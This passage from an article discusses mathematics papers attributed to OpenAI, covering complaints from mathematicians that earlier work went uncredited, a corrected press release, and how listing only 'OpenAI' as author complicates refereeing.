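One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument had appeared in a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI had effectively plagiarized it. The other result showed that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main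 result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade.

OpenAI later corrected the press release. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge, one of the critics, distinguished the company's publicity from its mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper on groups. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both earlier papers, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". A complaint about credit doesn't necessarily mean that a result is unoriginal, since a proof that uses other people's ideas can still contain something new.

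In May, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood had similarly criticized the unit distance paper for not properly referencing closely related ideas in the literature. Missing references also make a proof harder to check, because a specialist who knows where an idea came from can compare the new version with the original and focus on what has changed.

Another problem with the October manuscripts is that they list only "OpenAI" as the author. Wilton thought this implied that mathematics is no longer a human activity. It also makes refereeing harder, because referees normally send their questions to a person who understands the proof. When Nick Katz found the flaw in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he could ask Wiles about it. A reader who gets stuck on one of OpenAI's papers can report the difficulty to the company, but perhaps nobody there has ever understood the argument.
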